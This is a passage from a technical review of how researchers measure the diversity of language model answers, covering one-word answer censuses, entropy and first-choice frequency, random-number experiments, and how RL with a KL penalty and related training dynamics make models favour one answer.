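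Schaeffer and colleagues obtained nearly the same average within models, about 0.81, using their own prompts and a group of mostly newer models. They object to the baseline of unrelated prompts, which Jiang and colleagues themselves describe as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

A stricter baseline is the similarity between two replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs among replies from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts they separated ideas by clustering the replies' embeddings, and for 15 prompts they had a language model label each reply's main idea.

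| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two replies share an idea, because replies with different ideas can also exceed it. But this doesn't explain all of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported. In their study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas.

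The stricter baseline might hide some convergence. The different ideas also came from models, so any style the models share when writing about the same topic raises the baseline. Comparing the models with people would show how much of the similarity is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

A second measurement is similarly hard to interpret because nobody has measured what 25 truly diverse writers would produce. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models, selected the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about eight models on average. That is between the one model expected if every model had its own distinct answers and the about 22 that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate if the models were indistinguishable.

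The embedding evidence thus supports some convergence, but it is too weak to estimate confidently how much. Parikh's results are easier to interpret, because one-word answers either match or don't. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies. That shows strong agreement on simple prompts, though not necessarily on stories or advice.

### Errors from small samples

Experimenters usually estimate entropy by treating each answer's share of the sample as its true probability. This plug-in estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the sample size. With eight replies per prompt, as in Parikh's study, the estimate for a single prompt is at most 3 bits, even if the model has thousands of equally likely answers.

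The estimate is also too low on average, even when it is well below that ceiling. Some answers don't appear in the sample, and others appear more than once by chance, which makes the distribution look more uneven than it is. Suppose a model names ten fruits equally often. Its true entropy is 3.32 bits, but samples of eight answers give 2.38 bits on average, which corresponds to about five fruits instead of ten.

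The Miller–Madow correction adds (number of answers seen − 1) / (2 × number of draws) to the entropy in natural units. In the example, it raises the average estimate to about 2.80 bits, still well below the true value, because the formula can't recover answers that never appeared. Order 2 is easier to estimate. Set X has 45 pairs of draws, 22 of which match, so the estimated chance of a match is 0.49. Summing the squared sample shares gives 0.54, which is too high because it also counts each draw as matching itself. The next section covers the sampling error of first-choice frequency.

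These errors don't cancel out when we compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, because a small sample misses more answers from the more varied model. The true gap is therefore often wider than the measured one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten replies per prompt and grouped them by meaning. The base version of Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 groups and the fine-tuned version 2.58. The base model was near the maximum of ten, so a hundred draws would probably show a larger difference. But a reward model rated the base model's replies much lower, so some of the extra groups may have been poor answers.

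Temperature affects all these numbers too. The model that gives apple, mango and fig with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an effective number of 2.2 at temperature 1, but 1.4 at temperature 0.5 and 2.8 at temperature 2. Entropies are comparable only when the sampling settings and the number of draws are the same.

### Which answer has which probability

Even with unlimited samples, entropy can miss large changes in a model's answers, because it doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. Suppose a base model answers "fig" 70% of the time, "mango" 20% and "apple" 10%, and fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of fig and apple. The odds of apple against fig grow by a factor of 49, from 1:7 to 7:1, but the entropy stays at 1.16 bits and every Hill number stays the same.

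In Parikh's study, Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" in all eight runs when asked for a fruit. The entropy of that sample is zero, as it would be for a model that always answered "apple", the most common answer overall. Parikh's main score distinguishes the two cases by averaging the surprisal of a model's answers under the pooled answers of all the other models. An unusual answer therefore scores high even if the model never varies it.

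*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compares distributions option by option. One of its measures takes the most likely options that together make up 90% of a reference distribution and adds up the probability that another distribution gives them. With the base model above as the reference, these options are fig and mango. Their combined probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the swap, even though entropy stays the same.

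## First-choice frequency

First-choice frequency is the share of a model's replies to one prompt that give its most common answer. Many papers call it modal share. It is 0.7 for both fruit samples, so about seven in ten users would get the same fruit.

To measure first-choice frequency, an experimenter sends the same prompt many times, merges the different spellings of each answer, and divides the count of the most common answer by the number of valid replies. Every reply should come from a new conversation, because fine-tuned models tend to avoid repeating answers already in the text. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single reply. A fair generator most often produces three repeats in such a list, but the fine-tuned models most often produced none. Their numbers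 were spread much more evenly than when they gave one number per conversation, so a strong favorite can be hard to detect from a list.

A new conversation doesn't guarantee a fresh sample either. A provider may store a reply and return it when it receives the same prompt again, which would concentrate the answers however varied the model's own output is. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment did not rule this out. The replies may also come from more than one model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) concluded that one company selling access to Llama 4 Maverick was actually running Gemma 4, which the company denied. On the day of the test, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick appear to have reached that company.

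Merging spellings can also combine different answers. Keeping only the last word of each reply would turn "soy sauce" into "sauce", so Parikh first joined such names into one word. Parikh also kept similar words with different meanings separate, such as "serenity" and "serendipity".

Sampling settings can change the result more than any of the factors above. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) examined how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, picks a random number from 1 to 30. Its most common choice, 15, had a share of 0.36 at temperature 1 and 0.58 at temperature 0.7. Adding top-p sampling at 0.95 to the lower temperature raised the share to 0.80 on one computer and 0.68 on another. The two computers differed because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers made the cutoff.

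### Sampling error

Suppose a model gives the same answer in all eight samples. If the true share of that answer were p, this would happen with probability p^8, which is 5% when p is about 0.69. Eight identical answers are therefore compatible with a true share as low as that (the one-sided 95% lower limit). The limit rises to about 0.90 with 30 identical answers and 0.97 with 100.

Runs of identical answers are also common in models whose answers vary. A model with a true first-choice frequency of 0.9 on every prompt would still give eight identical answers on about 43% of prompts.

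Small samples overstate first-choice frequency when the answer distribution is flat. If a model names ten fruits equally often, its true first-choice frequency is 0.10. But in eight draws, some fruit will nearly always come up more than once by chance, and the most common one will make up 30% of the sample on average. The most common fruit will also change from sample to sample. Larger samples reduce both problems, but slowly. With a hundred draws, an observed share of 0.7 still has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

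Ansari avoided sampling error by computing answer probabilities directly for 18 families of open models. For each number in the range, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include every reply that begins with 1, such as "17". He added up the probabilities of the spellings he scored for each number and divided by the total for all valid numbers. To check the method, he drew 5,000 samples from Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7. The most common number's share was 0.587, close to the computed 0.579. However, only about 15% of this model's replies were bare numbers, so its first-choice frequency describes a minority of its replies.

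Exact computation also reveals favorites that sampling would miss. The base model of OLMo-2-7B gives its favorite number, 19, a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for a fair choice among 30 numbers. Distinguishing these values by sampling would take roughly a thousand draws. Exact computation requires access to a model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers, so most studies of commercial models still rely on sampling.

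### The One-Word Census

The figure for "oak" comes from the broadest of these studies, a census by Parikh, who sent each of 96 prompts eight times to each of 105 models from more than twenty developers, at a requested temperature of 1. Ninety-five of the prompts ask for a member of a category, in the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other is "Pick a word." Some models disappeared from the service before the prompt list was complete, which left 78,348 valid answers. Here are some of the results, pooled across all models.

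| Category | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Tree | oak | 95% |
| Flower | rose | 92% |
| Fruit | apple | 83% |
| Painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| Gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Virtue | honesty | 23% |

The top answer made up 58% of answers in the median category and at least 80% in each of the 28 most concentrated categories. The result for "Pick a word" is perhaps the strangest, because the prompt allows any word in the language. "Serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 answers, and the next most common word, "apple", made up 44.

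This agreement largely held without the one-word instruction. When Parikh removed the instruction and took the first answer in each longer reply, oak was just as dominant and rose nearly so. Names of people were an exception, with the most common painter changing from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, whose name doesn't fit into one word. Small or unusual models didn't cause the agreement, since the average top share was higher among the 87 models from major developers (64%) than among the other 18 (56%).

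Word frequency doesn't explain which answer models give most often or how large a share that answer gets. Parikh ranked every answer the models gave in a category by its frequency in ordinary text. The top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that the models picked. If models had chosen among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would have averaged a 12% share instead of 63%. Frequency still has some influence, since models tended to give more common words more often within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30).

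### One model's share and the pooled share

The shares in the table are calculated across all the models together, so they are not any single model's first-choice frequency. If one model always answers "apple" and another always answers "mango", each model has a first-choice frequency of 100%, but neither fruit exceeds 50% of the pooled answers.

If every model contributes the same number of answers, the pooled share can't exceed the models' average first-choice frequency, because each model's own favorite is at least as common in its replies as the pool's favorite is. Oak's 95% pooled share therefore implies that models gave their favorite tree in at least 95% of their samples on average. The 23% pooled share for virtues could mean either that individual models vary their answers or that each has a different favorite.

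In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) measured first-choice frequency separately for each model. He gave 165 models ten short tasks, such as naming a random animal or a favorite color, in four languages. He took 30 samples for most combinations of model, task and language, and 15 for expensive models. The median first-choice frequency over 6,572 combinations was 0.71. Samples this small somewhat overstate the frequency when answers are spread evenly, and the tasks range from coin flips to random words, so 0.71 only roughly indicates how strongly a typical model prefers one short answer.

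### Surprisal against the other models

Like entropy, first-choice frequency doesn't show whether a model's favorite is a common or an unusual one. The score that Parikh uses for this, answer-choice surprisal, has the following formula:

surprisal of an answer = −log2((count + 1) / (N + V))

The count is how often the other models gave that answer, N is how many answers they gave in total, and V is the number of different answers among them. Adding 1 to every count keeps an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to a prompt, with ten different answers among them. An answer they gave 790 times has a surprisal of 0.09 bits, one they gave 20 times has 5.3 bits, and one they never gave has 9.7 bits.

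A model's score is the average over all its answers. The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers appeared in no other model's output. Some of these were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but 15 of the 22 that Parikh checked by hand were valid.

A model can have a high average surprisal because it consistently gives an unusual answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, while most models answered "cheddar". A model with conventional favorites can also score high if it samples so widely that many of its answers are rare. In the census, average surprisal correlated strongly with the number of different answers a model gave (0.85).

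Greedy decoding should separate the effect of wide sampling from that of unusual first choices, because it leaves only the most likely answer. Parikh reran all the prompts at a requested temperature of 0 and scored the new answers against the original pool. The score of WizardLM-2, an open model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest in the rerun, so its unusual answers had come almost entirely from wide sampling. Phi-4's score fell from 5.30 to 3.32 but was still the highest, so some of its first choices are unusual.

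The test worked for only 58 of the 105 services. The hosts of the other 47 seem to have ignored the requested temperature, so their rerun just repeated the original experiment. These 47 include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Parikh counted a service as applying the requested temperature if its ratio of different answers to runs, measured over four runs, fell by at least 0.05. A model that hardly varies can't easily meet this criterion. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight runs, so its ratio over four runs could fall by 0.05 at most. A few of the 47 services may therefore have applied the temperature without a visible effect.

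A second score is the surprisal of each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. This score doesn't depend on the temperature setting.

| Model | Different answers in eight runs (average) | Surprisal, all answers | Surprisal, most frequent answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.6 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| WizardLM-2 | 4.0 | 3.04 | 1.95 |
| Mistral Nemo | 3.4 | 3.10 | 1.98 |

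The two Claude models' scores barely change, so the gap between them comes from their most frequent answers. The other two models' scores fall by more than one bit, but this measure doesn't fully separate a model's most frequent answer from sampling variation. WizardLM-2 scores 1.95 here and 0.94 under greedy decoding, probably because the most frequent of eight varied answers is often determined by chance. More samples would reduce this error.

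A served model's most common answer can also depend on settings other than temperature. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and 25 of those in the census let users turn this off. Turning it off raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so their answers were more conventional with reasoning on.

Training after pretraining can increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and the later V3.2 did so in only 7. Surprisal was 1.61 bits for V3-0324 and 3.23 for V3.2, but under greedy decoding the values were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03. Most of the difference therefore comes from how widely the two models sample rather than from their first choices. V3.2 went through both continued training and a new RL procedure, and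 the census can't separate their effects.

### Shared runner-up answers

When models didn't give the pool's favorite answer, they mostly agreed on another one. Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruit answers other than apple. Parikh calls this the runner-up consensus. Models differ in how far they follow it. The pool's second or third choice made up 82% of the different answers that Claude Opus 4.5 gave besides the pool's favorites, compared with 18% for Phi-4.

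The second most common answer in the pool is not necessarily any model's second choice, though. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered "mango" every time, so it is their first choice. If a model answers "apple" eight times out of eight, its answers don't show what its second choice would be.

Ruling out the most common answer gives more direct evidence. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Likewise, in an earlier version of the census, asking for an "unusual" fruit made durian the most common answer, at 44%.

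### Random numbers and games

When a model is asked for a random number, favoring any number is an error because the request specifies the correct distribution. There is no such standard for how often it should answer "oak" when asked for a tree.

West and Potts compared Llama 3.1 base models with four fine-tuned versions at each of two sizes, collecting 1,500 valid answers per model to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The fine-tuned models strongly favored 7, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten times as far from uniform or more. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

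People also prefer 7, but less strongly. Ansari cites psychological surveys in which 28% of respondents chose 7 when asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random integer from 1 to 10.

The correct first-choice frequency is sometimes higher than the lowest possible one. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B. The instruction affected which answer was more common but not how often it appeared. In some of their tests, the log-odds between the two most likely answers exceeded 14, whereas a 70/30 split has log-odds of about 0.85. Since temperature divides log-odds, restoring the split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

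*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar error with a prompt that doesn't ask for randomness. The prompt describes someone reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, but the correct value is just over 50%. The error is visible only in the probability, because "red" is the right answer under greedy decoding.

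Predictable models lose more often in some games. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their next-move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The program wins whenever the model makes that move, so the model's loss rate is roughly its average first-choice probability. A player choosing at random would lose a third of the rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49%, and Meta's own fine-tuned version lost 67%. In a hide-and-seek game, the program would find a player choosing at random about 14% of the time. It found the base model 25% of the time and the fine-tuned one 69%.

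Ansari compared 15 base models with their fine-tuned versions on numbers from 1 to 30, and every fine-tuned version had a distribution further from uniform. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the favorite number also changed. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favored 17, with a probability of 0.18, but the fine-tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.99. These changes are hard to reconcile with a general rule that fine-tuning only amplifies the base model's favorite. Some of them mean little, though, because a nearly flat distribution has no real favorite. The prompts also differed, since those for the base models included two worked examples and those for the fine-tuned models were chat requests. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning concentrates the distribution, but that the number it concentrates on can't be predicted from the base model.

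### Identifying a model from one-word answers

A few dozen one-word answers are usually enough to identify a model, even though models often agree. Parikh built a profile of each of 94 models by counting its answers to the census questions. To identify an unknown model, he calculated how likely its answers were under each profile and chose the model whose profile gave them the highest probability. With one answer to each of 40 questions, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. A question that nearly every model answers with "oak" contributes little. The method relies on questions where models differ and on rare answers that the same model tends to repeat.

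Bruckner used similar data to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. He compared full answer distributions across his ten tasks and four languages. At the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time.

Favorites are stable enough for this purpose. When Parikh retested 14 models after weeks or months, the most common answer matched the earlier one on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's samples matched on only 84%, though each half had fewer samples, so most of the mismatches over time are probably sampling error. Adding a short instruction before the question had a larger effect. Even "You are a helpful assistant" lowered the identification rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, so first-choice frequencies are comparable only if the whole prompt is the same.

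### Below the first choice

The identification experiments also show how much information the first choice leaves out. On a subset of questions that every model had answered eight times, Parikh's accuracy with 40 answers was 76% when he used only each model's most common answer and 92% when he used the counts of all the answers. The answers that a model gives in only one run out of eight help distinguish it from other models, but first-choice frequency treats them all alike.

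Fine-tuning can also change the order of those less common answers. When Ansari asked for numbers from 1 to 100, the base models chose multiples of ten (excluding the endpoint 100) at 0.92 times the rate expected by chance, while the fine-tuned models almost never chose them. Other multiples of five also became rarer, but only fell to 0.16 times the expected rate. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of the favorite number and lowered all the others proportionally, both groups would have shrunk by the same factor. First-choice frequency can't show this difference because it measures only the most common answer. The figures are medians over different sets of models, so they don't establish what happened in any one model.

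A high first-choice frequency also doesn't show how an answer became the favorite. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4b and Qwen3-8B both answer 17, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.96. The number was already the favorite in Qwen's base model, but in Gemma's it was slightly less likely than an average number.

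## Suppressed alternatives and a dominant answer

Suppose a fine-tuned model asked to name a fruit answers apple 80% of the time, mango 10% and fig 10%. Apple is a dominant answer, which means that its odds against all the others are high (here 4 to 1), whatever made them so. The base model could have looked like any of these:

| What fine-tuning did | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Promoted one answer | apple 0.5, mango 0.25, fig 0.25 |
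| Suppressed a particular alternative | apple 0.4, mango 0.05, fig 0.05, plum 0.5 |
| Sharpened all the odds | apple 0.586, mango 0.207, fig 0.207 |
| Kept an inherited favorite | apple 0.8, mango 0.1, fig 0.1 |
| Removed a wrong answer | apple 0.4, mango 0.05, fig 0.05, carrot 0.5 |

Promotion multiplied apple's odds relative to the other fruits combined by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. Suppression removed plum, the base model's most likely answer, and the probabilities of the other three fruits rose in proportion. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales, which makes likely answers more probable relative to unlikely ones. The power in the table is two, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

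The plum and carrot rows contain the same numbers and differ only in that a carrot isn't a fruit, so deciding whether users lost anything from the change requires judging the answer itself. Real training can also combine several of these histories, for example by removing carrots and promoting apples at the same time.

### Why scores cannot separate the histories

Any score computed from the fine-tuned model's answers alone is the same for all five histories, because the answers have the same distribution. Scoring the base model as well identifies the inherited favorite, because in that history the scores don't change, but it doesn't reliably separate the others. First-choice frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.8 both when fine-tuning promotes apple and when it deletes plum. Entropy falls to 0.92 bits in both cases, from 1.50 bits in the first and 1.46 in the second. The 0.04-bit difference between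 the starting values is smaller than the sampling error of a hundred draws.

A more sensitive score would not solve the problem. If we swap the probabilities of apple and mango in the base model with apple at 0.5, mango starts at 0.5 and apple and fig at 0.25 each. First-choice frequency, entropy and all the other Hill numbers are the same for both base models, and they are also the same after fine-tuning. These scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though fine-tuning multiplied the odds of apple against mango by 4 in the first, from 2:1 to 8:1, and by 16 in the second, from 1:2 to 8:1, which changed the most likely answer. Embedding-based scores might differ slightly if apples resemble figs more than mangoes do, but that difference would reflect the fruits and not the training.

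### What both distributions leave undecided

Comparing the two distributions answer by answer shows that plum is missing and that the most common answer has changed. It still doesn't show whether apple went up or the other fruits went down.

In the earlier example, apple has probability 0.5 and mango and fig have 0.25 each. Multiplying apple by four gives 2, 0.25 and 0.25, which rescale to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 so that they sum to one. Dividing mango and fig by four instead gives 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which rescale to the same probabilities. Raising apple fourfold and lowering mango and fig fourfold are two descriptions of the same change. Rescaling cancels any factor that all the answers share, so the result depends only on their odds against one another. Similarly, when the euro rises against the dollar, the exchange rate alone can't show whether the euro grew stronger or the dollar weaker.

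Sharpening can also produce this change. Cubing the three base probabilities gives 0.125, 0.0156 and 0.0156, which rescale to the same 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

So "suppressed" can only mean that an answer's odds against the other answers fell during fine-tuning. Mango is a suppressed alternative here because its odds fell from 1:3 to 1:9, even if training only rewarded apple and never penalized mango. Finding out why the odds fell takes more information.

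Some of that information is in the odds among the alternatives, just as a third currency helps to interpret an exchange rate. In the example above, mango and fig started out equal, which hid the difference between promotion and sharpening. A base model with unequal alternatives shows it:

| Change | Apple | Mango | Fig | Odds of apple against mango | Odds of mango against fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
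| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Apple multiplied by four | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Fig divided by four | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| All probabilities cubed | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Promoting apple doesn't change the odds of mango against fig, and suppressing fig doesn't change the odds of apple against mango. Cubing changes both because it multiplies every log-odds by three. Measuring these odds takes many samples because the alternatives are rare in the models one wants to study. A hundred draws from the last row would contain about 17 mangoes and 5 figs, which is too few figs to rule out that the odds of mango against fig had stayed at 1.5.

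The training data also distinguishes models that reached the same output distribution in different ways. An experimenter can check whether figs appeared among the rejected replies, or apples among the examples to imitate, and can change the data to test whether it mattered. Finally, an answer that has disappeared under one prompt may return under another. Two models may reply identically to "Name a fruit" and never mention plums, but if one readily names plums when asked for a different fruit, it has kept an answer that a model that never names them has lost.

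### What RL with a KL penalty aims for

The rest of this section works from the other direction and asks which change in the odds each kind of training produces. RL with a KL penalty is the easiest case because its best possible result has an exact formula, the one introduced earlier for the odds of two replies. Write b(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximize

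objective = sum of p(y) × r(y) − β × sum of p(y) × ln(p(y) / b(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now define a target distribution

p*(y) = b(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/b(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels b(y) and leaves

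objective = β ln Z − β × sum of p(y) × ln(p(y) / p*(y))

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between the trained model and the target. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the best possible model is p*.

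Suppose apple starts with probability 0.5 and earns a reward 0.1 higher than every other fruit. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of exp(1), about 2.7, and its probability reaches 0.73. At β = 0.02, its odds grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and its probability reaches 0.99. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that researchers commonly use values of β as low as 0.001. At that value, if two answers start equally likely and one earns a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A model that has learned this objective perfectly will practically always give the same answer, so its low diversity doesn't show that the training went wrong.

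Only differences in reward affect the optimum, because Z cancels anything added to all the rewards. Rewarding one answer therefore has the same optimum as penalizing all the others by the same amount. For example, giving apple 0.1 more leads to exactly the same optimum as giving every other fruit 0.1 less. This equivalence is the counterpart in training of the limit on what two distributions can reveal.

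The formula connects most of the five histories with a pattern of rewards. If apple gets a higher reward than the other fruits, which all get the same reward, apple's probability rises and the odds of mango against fig don't change. If only plum gets a lower reward, its probability is the only one that falls. When all the rewards are equal, the model keeps its starting distribution, including any favorite. If every fruit gets a reward of 1 and carrots get 0, training at β = 0.1 reduces the probability of carrots from 50% to less than 0.01% without changing the odds among the fruits.

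The size of β can also determine which answer the trained model is most likely to give. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0, but the starting model is about 6.7 times as likely to give the first. After training, the two are equally likely if β is about 0.13, and the higher-reward answer is more likely only if β is smaller. Two developers who start from the same model and use the same rewards could therefore end up with different dominant answers if they choose different values of β.

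*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives some probability to every answer that had any in the starting model, but that probability may be too small to show up in a sample. If plum starts at 50% and its reward is 0.1 lower than that of the other fruits, at β = 0.02 it falls to about 0.7%, and a hundred draws would include no plum about half the time.

### Equal rewards in practice

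According to the formula, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case where this should have preserved some variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The starting model favored 1. Across a range of values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with a standard penalty ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1.

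The optimum can't fully explain this result. It would preserve the starting model's preference for 1, whereas most runs exaggerated that preference and a few apparently reversed it. The path that training takes probably matters. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and turns these into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. In the simplest form of RL, a training step changes the logit of each answer in proportion to

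probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the model gives 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.2, and a badly formatted reply otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so the logit of 1 rises by 0.12 and that of 2 by only 0.04, although both earn the same reward. The odds of 1 over 2 keep growing for as long as the model still makes mistakes. Once the mistakes are gone, the rewards no longer change these odds, and only the KL penalty moves them back toward their starting value. With a small β this happens slowly, so training may stop long before the odds recover. Chance in the early samples could explain the runs that ended on 2.

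*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing average reward pushes models toward collapse, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes rare good answers count for more. The resulting model gives answers in proportion to their rewards, so equally good answers become equally likely.

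GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective and change the rewards. Their method gives every sufficiently good answer a bonus that offsets its lower starting probability. If apple starts at 0.5 and mango at 0.25, then at β = 0.1 mango needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, for the two to be equally likely at the optimum. In many runs on the number task, the model trained this way learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the right format. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts, where the average number of distinct kinds of reply was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the version of the method, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 for standard RL. The standard errors were about 0.25, and an embedding-based diversity score didn't improve.

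### A reward for familiar text

Rewards learned from people may favor familiar text, which would sharpen all the odds together. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting method, proposes this explanation for mode collapse. It cites psychological research in which people preferred text that was familiar and easy to process, and calls the resulting pattern in human ratings typicality bias. In its model, the reward for a reply is

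r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln b(y)

plus noise. The starting model's log probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures how much raters favor it. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the second term into a power, because exp((α/β) × ln b(y)) equals b(y)^(α/β). Multiplying by the b(y) already in the formula gives

p*(y) is proportional to b(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y / β)

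When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is twice β, the power is three, as in the cubed row of the table above. Typicality bias therefore favors whichever of these answers the starting model already made more likely.

To estimate α, the paper uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. Each estimate has an uncertainty of 0.07, so a positive value is very unlikely to be due to chance.

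The data support the existence of the bias much better than they support any particular strength. Some of what α measures could be a preference for good writing, because replies with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, grammar or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The estimates are also hard to convert into an amount of sharpening, because the fit uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. With β at 0.05 and on the same reward scale, an α of 0.57 would mean a power of about 12 for one-token replies, but only about 1.1 for 100-token replies, where the average is a hundredth of the total.

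If fine-tuning only sharpens the base model's distribution, both models should have the same most likely answer, because raising probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order. In Ansari's random-number experiments, the most likely answer usually changed, which suggests that a bias toward the base model's likely answers isn't the only cause.

### How a penalty can raise the favorite

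At the optimum, a penalty on "plum" lowers its probability and leaves the relative odds of the other fruits unchanged, but individual training steps can behave differently. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that penalizing an unlikely answer can move probability from nearly all the answers to the most likely one. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model gives apple 0.60, mango 0.30, fig 0.08 and plum 0.02, and training penalizes plum by lowering its log probability. One step of unit size along the gradient, which is the direction of fastest change, does the following to the logits:

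- Plum's logit falls by one minus its probability, or 0.98.
- Every other logit rises by that answer's own probability: 0.60 for apple, 0.30 for mango and 0.08 for fig.

Exponentiating and rescaling gives new probabilities of 0.69, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.005. Mango and fig both lost probability, although training penalized neither and both their logits rose. The total before rescaling grew by a factor of 1.59, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than ln 1.59, or 0.47. Apple was the only answer whose logit rose that much. It gained about 0.087 in probability, of which just 0.015 came from plum and the rest from mango and fig.

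The same rule has the opposite effect if the penalized answer is the favorite:

| One step from the same model | Apple | Mango | Fig | Plum | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| Penalize plum | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.14 |
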